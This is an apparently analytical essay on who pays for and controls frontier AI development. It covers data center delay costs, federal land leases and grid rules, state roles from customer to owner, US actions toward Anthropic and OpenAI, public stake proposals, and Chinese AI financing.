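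### What a year is worth

The Carnegie study, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), also estimated what these delays cost. Its authors modelled the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years, with local construction costs, power prices, taxes and building times. In the United States, the site was worth about $10 billion to its owner over its life. They then changed one assumption at a time:

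| Change to the American site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

A delay is expensive because the site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The owner still gets most of that money, but later. The loss is about the same as from receiving $10 billion one year late at an interest rate a little under 6%.

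Doubling the price of electricity adds an amount equal to the site's whole power bill. Under this model, then, a government would help the site's owner more by getting the site connected a year sooner than by giving it free electricity for twelve years. If the loss grows in proportion to the site's size, a year's delay costs a one-gigawatt data center $5.5 billion. A loan guarantee that cut the interest on the full $38 billion building cost from 9% to 6% would take nearly five years to save that much.

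A company can raise money from many investors, but it usually has only one county or utility commission to ask for a given approval. Public permission can therefore be worth more to a well-financed developer than public money. Phillips-Robins et al. similarly advise governments to speed up approvals rather than subsidize energy for an industry that is already lucrative.

A government can't remove all of the delay, because granting permits doesn't make electrical transformers arrive sooner. In the model, 5% more revenue from customers raises the site's value by 8.5%, or about $850 million, which is more than a year's delay takes away.

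The Carnegie Endowment model uses a 100-megawatt site, which is too small for frontier training today, and much of the relevant data is private. The model also assumes that the owner pays for the site from its own cash. A developer that borrows would owe interest while the chips sat idle, so a delay would probably cost it more.

Building times explain most of the differences between the ten countries compared, which did not include China. The United Arab Emirates came first, with an average of 22 months from project approval to running chips, not counting any delay from the war with Iran. Officials there can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI. The United States came second with 24 months, and Germany came last with 42. One more year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The timelines exclude land permitting before construction,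 so they may understate how much governments matter.

### What Washington has done

The federal government has used its land, its permits and its regulators to shorten the wait, mostly without paying for the data centers.

**Federal land.** In January 2025, President Biden signed Order 14141, which directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease for frontier AI data centers. President Trump revoked it that July but kept the idea of using federal land. RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects* reports that his new order dropped Biden's clean-energy conditions. Three of the resulting projects have named developers:

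| Site | Developer | Data center | New generation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts, mostly gas | Lease announced in March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts of gas | Completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | About 2 gigawatts of gas, then nuclear | Lease under negotiation |

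Private companies are supposed to pay for these projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes the Paducah project as a privately funded investment of more than $100 billion. For a site in Idaho, the department told applicants that it would provide no funding and expected rent mainly in cash, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

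Public money can still help fund the power plants. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which invited offers for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, requires projects to be viable without government money but refers applicants to the department's loan office. That office can lend up to 80% of an energy project's eligible cost for up to thirty years. A project that gets federal land at below-market rent may have trouble getting such a loan, because the law limits how much federal help one project can receive.

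Part of the money for gas plants at Portsmouth comes from a trade and investment agreement between the United States and Japan, which includes $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for 9.2 gigawatts of generation there (Department of Energy, 2026). This is the closest these federal projects come to a state paying for frontier AI, but the money buys electricity and gives neither government an AI model.

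**Permits.** Trump's July 2025 executive order, *EO 14318*, directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and the power plants that serve them. A project can qualify if it costs at least $500 million or adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, according to LegisTrack. The order also told the Commerce Secretary to launch a financial support initiative, which could include loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. The federal government had therefore created a way to provide public money some months before OpenAI's finance chief mentioned a "backstop".

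**Grid rules.** In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked FERC to speed up grid connections for large power users. In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large users or change them. The topics included connection studies, cost sharing, and data centers that have their own generation or can cut their use when power is short. In *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026), the law firm Foley & Lardner notes that the orders did not themselves change any operator's charges or rules. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, write that FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted.

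Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes faster routes to a grid connection that some grid operators had already created. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States, aims to decide on large connections within 90 days. It can also connect a data center before grid upgrades are finished if the site accepts interruptible service, an arrangement that can last up to seven years. PJM has a temporary fast track for up to ten large power plants a year. An applicant must control its site, have a commitment from the state's siting authority on the construction schedule, and put down $15,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for a gigawatt.

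PJM also wanted the right to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan in October, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large users in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A year after the Energy Secretary's request, much of the reform is still only proposed.

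The Energy Department can issue emergency orders requiring a power plant to run for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open. Such orders help maintain the electricity supply for everyone on the grid, including data centers, but they don't give any particular developer a grid connection.

Technology companies have announced nuclear deals that could supply about 13 gigawatts by the mid-2030s, according to Clean Power Press's (2026) summary of another Carnegie paper. One deal would restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft. Even if every deal succeeds, the output would cover less than a fifth of forecast American data center demand through 2035. The companies sign these contracts themselves, but a reactor cannot run without federal approval. A developer on federal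 land at Oak Ridge could seek that approval from the Energy Department instead of the usual nuclear regulator.

### States, counties and household bills

Developers have so far been able to avoid local opposition by building where data centers are welcome. The Carnegie study found that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. This is becoming harder as legislators in several states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, and officials in many cities and counties propose blocking new data centers. According to the study, the broadest of these efforts will probably fail, but opposition is growing fast.

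Much of the opposition is about electricity bills. Data centers' share of American electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, according to a study reported by Fortune (2026). The study projected that average wholesale power costs could rise by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade, mainly because of data centers, and that generation costs in Virginia could rise by as much as 57%. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. If it made up half, a 29% increase would raise the bill by about 15%.

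The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, began a public campaign in May 2026 against the idea that data centers are the main cause of higher electricity bills (Colman, 2026, *Data center industry confronts the affordability debate*). The think tank ITIF also denies that growth in data centers must raise household bills, in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them*.

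Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026) found in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* that residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. They attribute this to several causes that vary by region, including the cost of strengthening and expanding the grid. Google's charitable arm supported the paper, but its explanation is consistent with the size of the industry. Data centers used under 5% of the country's power in 2023, so they are unlikely to explain the whole national increase. They can still explain a good deal of the increase in Virginia, where many of them share one grid.

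Whether the opposition spreads may depend on who pays for the grid upgrades. Amazon has signed an agreement with a Pennsylvania utility that sets out what Amazon must pay for upgrades to serve a planned data center. Orrick writes that such agreements often require financial security based on ten years of expected energy costs, so that other customers do not have to pay if the data center closes or never opens. The Trump administration's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" has the same aim. Under it, SB Energy promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission at Portsmouth.

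Local opposition also makes federal help more valuable. Officials are using federal land partly to overcome that opposition, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Federal property at Oak Ridge isn't subject to the city's zoning rules, although the Energy Department promises to coordinate with local governments. States still have a role when projects lease federal land. For example, the agreement to supply power at Paducah needs approval from Kentucky's utility commission.

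US voters elected a new Congress and most state governors in November 2026. Most winners take office in January, so any new data center laws from them are still to come. The state results may matter more than the congressional ones, because states regulate utilities and decide how freely counties can refuse a data center.

### Is power a cost or a limit?

The case that power is a solvable cost rests on electricity's small share of a data center's revenue, which is below 5% in the Carnegie model's baseline. An owner can therefore pay double for power and still do well. High prices also make expensive alternatives, such as on-site turbines and batteries, worth buying. Better rules help too. Texas lets power plants connect before all the transmission upgrades are finished and limits their output when lines are full. It connects them in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere.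 The Carnegie study cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union would have room for 110 gigawatts of new data centers if those sites cut their use of grid power 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

People who see power as the main limit point out that even well-funded companies can't quickly buy equipment that factories have already sold to someone else. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called power his company's biggest issue. AI data centers will probably need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to an Epoch AI estimate in the Carnegie study. If three-quarters of that were in the United States, roughly its share of the world's AI computing in 2025, the country would need 75 gigawatts for AI alone. By one estimate, it added only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023.

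The two views partly concern different periods. Over the next two years, power looks like a cost for a single rich developer, since the largest data centers are already approaching a gigawatt and their owners found ways to supply them. Toward 2030, it looks more like a limit on how fast the whole industry can expand, because a developer that outbids others for turbines leaves fewer for the rest. A government could relieve some of that pressure by approving transmission lines and power plants sooner, which is a stronger reason for companies to seek its help than any present shortage of money.

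China's electricity generation rose from a third of the American level in 2000 to nearly two and a half times that level in 2024. In 2023 China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours, compared with 4,300 in the United States. Running 75 gigawatts of data centers all year would take about 15% of the American total and 7% of China's. The Chinese government can also override local opposition and speed up permits.

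China's lead in electricity hasn't given it the lead in AI, because it is short of chips. It probably made no more than 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and the Carnegie study projects 1% to 2% in 2026. The study concludes that China has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. Cheap electricity would help China much more if it could make or import far more chips. Until then, its lead in electricity may matter mainly in American politics, because it gives officials in Washington a reason to treat a delayed power line as a national security problem.

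### Does permission become control?

Permits let governments influence where a data center is built, how soon it opens and how much power it can draw. Most of these decisions are made before construction, when nobody knows which models the site will train. Authority over them is also divided, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can't approve a county's zoning and a county can't regulate a developer's site in another state. An official could trade a permit for control of a model only if the developer had no other viable site.

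Federal leases could come closer to government control, because one department would own the land for decades. For example, a developer that wants to build a one-gigawatt data center on federal land might be offered a lease with conditions about AI or one without them.

**The lease with conditions follows Biden's order.** The order generally asked applicants to describe the frontier training they planned at the site and how they would keep it secure (Federal Register, 2025). Officials would also consider applicants' plans for deploying the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to the American Public Power Association, the contracts were to provide for evaluations of how models developed on federal land would affect national security. If the lease contains only these duties, officials learn early about a training run and may discover a dangerous ability before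 the public does, but they don't decide when the run starts or stops, and they don't receive a copy of the model to use as they like. The lease therefore fails both parts of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government-led project.

The commitments that the Energy Department has published for the Portsmouth lease cover property and power, but not AI models. SB Energy must pay for transmission and faster clean-up of the site, and the campus must reduce its use of grid power or supply backup power in emergencies.

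Leasing federal land for AI projects would give the US government a landlord's powers over them. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department can enter the property, refuse to let the tenant transfer the lease, and end the lease under conditions that the contract will define. It also checks tenants for foreign influence throughout the lease. When the lease ends, the department can keep the buildings without paying for them. It may also become a customer, since one of its stated aims is to find projects that could support the neighbouring national laboratory's own AI computing as early as October 2028.

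If officials wanted the developer to stop a training run, the lease with conditions could give them grounds to threaten it after a bad security evaluation, as long as the contract required the developer to pass. Under the other lease, they would have to find a breach of the property terms or use a separate law, such as the Defense Production Act. In either case, the developer could copy the half-trained model to another data center and continue there if it had enough chips.

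The threat of losing a federal site is weak unless a company has most of its chips on federal land, because a company with many other data centers can work around the loss. If the grid had no spare capacity elsewhere, a developer that lost a gigawatt might need two years or more to replace it, and few would risk that delay for one training run. No frontier developer seems to depend that heavily on federal land in 2026. The Paducah campus won't be complete until 2031, and the Savannah River project doesn't have a lease yet.

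## In what ways can a state be involved in an AI developer, from customer to owner?

A government can take at least nine roles in relation to an AI developer, including landlord. The table lists them roughly by how deeply the government is involved. It assumes ordinary terms, though any contract can add to them.

| Role | What the state pays | What it learns | What it can stop | Who bears a loss |
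|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The price of the service | How the model performs in its own offices | Its own purchases | The company |
| Evaluator with early access | Its testers' time | What an unreleased model can do | Nothing, if access is voluntary | The company |
| Provider of land or power | Land, and sometimes loans for power plants | The plans for the site | Use of the site, if the tenant breaks the lease | Mostly the company |
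| Lender or guarantor | A loan, or nothing until a default | The company's finances | Whatever the loan terms forbid | Shareholders first, then the treasury |
| Minority shareholder | The price of the shares, or nothing for a gift | What other shareholders learn | Very little | All shareholders, including the treasury |
| Holder of a veto share | Usually nothing | What it needs to judge certain decisions | Those decisions | The other owners |
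| Director of priorities under emergency law | The price of its orders | Whatever the law lets it demand | Other customers' orders, for a while | Customers who have to wait |
| Sole funder of a contractor | All the costs | Nearly everything | The whole programme | The treasury |
| Owner | The purchase price, then all the costs | Everything | Everything | The treasury |

A veto share, or golden share, lets its holder block certain decisions however little of the company it owns. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025, without paying for it, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That share lets the president block decisions such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let a government block the sale of the company or the publication of a model's weights.

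The main American emergency law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies accept federal orders and fill them before anyone else's. The government pays for what it orders, and the act protects the company from lawsuits by customers who have to wait. President Biden used the act in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government. The Cairo Review argues that this made it normal for the government to have visibility into frontier AI, even though it seized nothing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

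The last two roles are expensive. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories on federal money, and a state could fund an AI developer in the same way. Buying one outright would cost far more. Anthropic's market value of $2.2 trillion is nearly a third of what the federal government spends in a year.

A government can also use trade or security laws to restrict a developer without taking on any of these roles. American officials did this to Anthropic twice in 2026.

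### The Pentagon as an unhappy customer

In late 2025, the Pentagon insisted that a $200 million deal allow "any lawful use" of Anthropic's Claude models, according to *AI giant Anthropic plans to sell shares in US*. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that officials had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop the exceptions. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

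The Pentagon chose to label Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a step that shuts a company's products out of defence contracts. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Officials could make the same argument about any developer that updates and monitors its own models. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

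At Anthropic's November sales rate, $200 million is less than one day's revenue, so as a customer the Pentagon had little power over the company. The designation could hurt more, because defence contractors buy AI models too. In this case the developer did not need money, and the Pentagon wanted to decide how the military could use a model it was already paying for.

The Cairo Review expects such disputes to push governments towards more control. Once a model becomes indispensable to the military, officials are less willing to accept a supplier's veto. Reports in June suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, was already using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

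### Thirty days of early access

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government evaluate some AI models before release. The NSA's director decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

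The order's stated motive was security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts defending government networks and critical infrastructure first among the order's aims. The government pays only for its own testing and gives the developer no money.

A 30-day wait would use up a quarter of the leading developers' average four-month lead over open-weight models. It would cause no delay if the developer had already planned to spend those weeks on its own tests.

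An earlier version of the executive order went further. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, officials had been considering a 90-day review. Trump put off signing that version in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The voluntary scheme will probably be close to mandatory in practice, according to the Mondaq analysis, because a company that refuses risks harm to its reputation and closer scrutiny from security officials.

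### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after the voluntary scheme began, the government used a much stronger power. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5, which was publicly available, and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day.

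The legal basis was export control, which normally governs what companies may sell or send abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the United States' use of export controls on frontier AI. It advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow workaround, which exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially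 halt new releases across the industry. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because many of the details remain classified or disputed, according to the Cairo Review.

The Commerce Department lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 30, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

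Anthropic bore the loss. Its revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May, or nearly $130 million a day. The share that depended on the two models isn't public, but if it was a tenth, and none of those customers switched to Anthropic's other models, eighteen days without the two models would have cost about $230 million.

For those eighteen days, the government decided whether a company could sell its model, without having paid for the model or taken a copy. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test wouldn't count this as a government-led project, because officials had no power over training. Under their definition, a government also gets control over deployment by acquiring the model, but here it got that control through a letter alone.

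Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, pointed out that investors now had to consider that the government could shut down Anthropic's products. Five months later, investors paid more than the planned price range in the company's record share offering, apparently because they expected such shutdowns to be rare or short. If they came to expect long ones, state control would make private money harder to raise, and the developer might then need public money.

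Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Does this amount to soft nationalization?

The Cairo Review describes soft nationalization in three stages. In the first, the state gains visibility into developers' work through evaluations, reporting and security rules. In the second, it puts conditions on some training runs and releases. In the third, developers run classified projects, the military depends on their models, and officials direct some of the developers' computing capacity. An outright takeover becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis occurs.

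By this account, the United States has largely entered the first stage, and the Fable 5 ban was an improvised version of the second. The NSA's reported use of Mythos looks like an early part of the third. The Cairo Review expects developers to end up like defence companies, which stay private but depend on the state and put its needs first in an emergency. It considers a state takeover less likely, partly because a takeover would cause legal fights over compensation, liability and constitutional rights.

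"Nationalization" can be defined too broadly. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), S. Yash Kalash, a fellow at a Canadian think tank, counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases as nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun. Under that definition, governments have nationalized most of the aircraft and drug industries. The definition also groups subsidies, which give a developer money, with export bans, which reduce its revenue. The cost forecast concerns only involvement that gives developers money.

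Political scientists have a theory of when states choose rules over ownership. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, start from a trade-off: a state that relies on private experts gets better technology but has less control, and tightening control makes the experts less useful. They distinguish four ways of handling it:

| | Cooperative | Coercive |
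|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | Voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts | Binding rules, monitoring and penalties |
| **State capacity** | Joint projects with companies | In-house development that makes companies dispensable |

The form of involvement officials choose depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the rivalry with other states is. Fast change favours leaving companies alone, since bureaucrats can't keep up, while intense rivalry favours control. The theory predicts that officials will impose binding rules when they badly need both private skill and control, and will move development in-house only when control matters more to them than private skill.

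American officials faced strong pressure of both kinds in 2026, and within a month they moved back and forth between cooperative and coercive rules. That loosely fits the theory, although Johansen and Kruck tested it on decades of American policy towards autonomous weapons. The theory also suggests that a takeover would be more likely if AI progress slowed while the rivalry with China stayed intense, because the state would have less to lose by pushing private experts aside. The cost of development isn't one of the theory's two drivers.

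The Cairo Review warns that each time Washington uses rules to control AI developers, open models, particularly Chinese ones, become more attractive to customers who don't want the US government to be able to switch off their software.

### Intel and the Genesis Mission

The federal government has bought shares in companies, but so far not in a frontier developer. In August 2025, it took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each, Tom's Hardware reports. The stake cost about $8.9 billion, nearly all of which the government had already awarded to Intel. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, write that the stake was worth five times as much by July 2026.

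Intel fits the cost argument best. Chip factories get more expensive with each generation, and Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024. But officials justified the deal that gave the government shares in Intel by citing national security and a better return for taxpayers, and the deal mostly changed the terms of existing support. The shares also brought little control. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. The deal does discourage Intel from giving up majority ownership of its factories, because the government could then buy another 5% of the company cheaply.

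According to Wilkins and Tucker, the administration has announced share deals with more than two dozen companies, in industries from rare earths to energy. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the Commerce Department agreed in May 2026 to grant about $2 billion to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD instead agreed to give the state 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, which cost the state nothing to grant.

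The Genesis Mission comes closer to public AI development. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Under the order, the Energy Department is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use that platform to train AI models for research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to take part.

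Of the nine roles, the state has three here: it owns the platform and is a customer and partner of the companies. In Johansen and Kruck's terms, it is a joint project. Officials can decide what the laboratories train, so they have full control over the laboratories' own scientific models, but not over Claude or GPT. The motive is faster science and technological leadership over rivals. The order itself provided no new money, and it was not a response to a developer running out of funds.

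### The talks about public stakes

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, long before the dispute over GPT-5.6. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and could distribute the returns to American households. On June 5, Trump confirmed that officials were discussing the idea and said the public could essentially become "a partner with the companies".

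By July, the proposal was for a 5% stake, and the Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks about it. TechSpot added that Altman wanted other leading developers to contribute 5% each too, to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its own 5% would have been worth about $43 billion. The company would donate the shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, so OpenAI would receive no public money.

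A bill Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the resulting sovereign wealth fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill covers voting shares, and Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year.

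| | OpenAI's proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each company | 5% | 50% |
| How the state gets it | Donation | Tax |
| New money for the developer | None | None |
| Control | Little | Enough votes to block any shareholder decision |

Paying every American $1,000 would take about $340 billion a year, or 5% of the fund's value. The companies would struggle to supply that in cash. A $7 trillion fund would have to include hyperscalers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the hyperscalers as a group already spend more on capital investment than they take in from operations. The fund could sell shares to raise the money, but the companies would then compete with it for investors. Sanders's bill could therefore make new data centers harder to finance.

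Each side had political reasons. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes growing anger among Trump's supporters about lost jobs and the power of AI companies. TechSpot writes that OpenAI was responding to closer scrutiny of its most advanced systems, and that Altman thought a stake could improve relations with regulators. But he had raised the idea more than a year earlier, so scrutiny can't be the whole explanation. Sanders wanted the public to share the wealth. None of these motives depends on a developer being unable to pay for its next model.

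The talks seem to have stalled after the summer. In early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Sanders's bill could face constitutional challenges, according to an August report for Congress described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea being discussed. There was no sign of an agreement by early December.

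Anthropic's share offering has made a voluntary deal with the company harder. A gift of 5% of the company would be worth about $110 billion at the early December price, more than it raised from the public in November. Its new shareholders would give up part of what they had just bought.

### Should the public own part of a developer?

Wilkins and Tucker argue that ownership could give the public some say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They point out that governments in Europe and Asia hold shares in many companies, including Volkswagen and Renault. Kalash makes the more limited argument that the public should get something back because developers benefit from public research, power and contracts. Kalash adds that a small public stake might help companies that many people distrust.

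Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both small and large government stakes. He expects that officials who co-own AI systems would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, replacing competition among many developers. To share the gains from AI or make it safer, he would use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Sacks also warned against nationalization and called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

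A tax on profits would raise little from a company that is losing money, as OpenAI is. A government stake can gain value years before the company makes a profit. It can also become worthless, whereas the government keeps any tax it has already collected.

Kalash supports public stakes but worries that a state that owns part of a developer will regulate it less strictly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. If a safety rule cut that company's value by a tenth, the treasury would lose $6 billion on paper with a 2% stake, or $150 billion with a 50% stake. Officials who had promised voters a dividend might hesitate to impose such a rule.

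Kalash proposes separating the owner from the regulator. A separate fund would hold the shares, with few or no votes and no power over what the models produce, while courts and independent regulators would apply the same rules to every company. This would reduce the conflict, but it would also remove most of the say that Wilkins and Tucker want the public to have. A stake with enough votes to influence a developer would bring back the danger that Thierer describes. Supporters of public ownership therefore have to choose between gaining influence and avoiding that danger. If the public mainly wants the money, it has little reason to accept the risks of a voting stake.

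**A state that owns shares may also refuse to let the company fail.** Kimball (2026) makes this objection to Sanders's plan in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*. Suppose a slump threatens to wipe out $400 billion of a developer's value, and $100 billion of public money would prevent that. A fund that owned half the company would avoid a $200 billion loss, twice the cost of the rescue. A fund that owned 5% would avoid only a $20 billion loss, so it would need some other reason to spend the money.

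Kalash wants any public stake to come with a rule against automatic rescue. Such a rule would be easy to write while share prices were rising but harder to keep in a slump, when the fund's losses would be reducing every household's dividend. A state that had taken half of a developer to share its profits could then end up keeping it in business after other investors leave.

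## Who pays for frontier AI in China, the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere?

The Chinese developer DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October 2026, and state-owned investors supplied about 27% of it. Their share of its first funding round, in June, was only 2%. These figures come from 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays reporting by the American news site The Information. If rising costs push developers towards governments, China is a likely place for this to happen early, because its developers earn far less than their American rivals and its government routinely invests in companies.

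### A tenth of the revenue

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a study of how Chinese AI companies make money. Six leading firms together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. A summary by 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives the annualized revenue of each:

| Company | AI revenue, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
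| Z.ai (Zhipu) | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| Anthropic | $65 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, so they leave out whatever AI adds to advertising and online shopping.

Chinese consumers use AI heavily but rarely pay for it. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day, according to Huxiu. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of MiniMax's app users paid for its apps.

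These companies also lose sales by publishing their model weights. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August, other companies began selling access to it within hours. Twenty days later, 26 other companies were selling access, and Z.ai's share of the model's use on the marketplace OpenRouter had fallen from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models.

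China and the United States are both building AI infrastructure far ahead of sales, though China is spending about a sixth as much. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026), based on a survey of 13 companies, forecasts that Chinese capital expenditure on AI infrastructure will double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese labs' revenue covers less than 8% of that. In the United States, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of $105 billion would cover 13% of this year's data center investment, which Rhodium Group puts at around $800 billion.

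### Parent companies, banks and stock markets

Several of China's best models come from divisions of large internet companies, which fund them with money from their other businesses. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March, up from 86 billion the year before, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (Bank of Finland, 2026). Much of the increase went to cloud computing and data centers.

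That source of money is running out. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan left over after capital spending in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in. Their income depends on Chinese households, who are spending cautiously. Profit at Alibaba's shopping business fell 44% in its last financial year, mainly because of a price war over deliveries and discounts.

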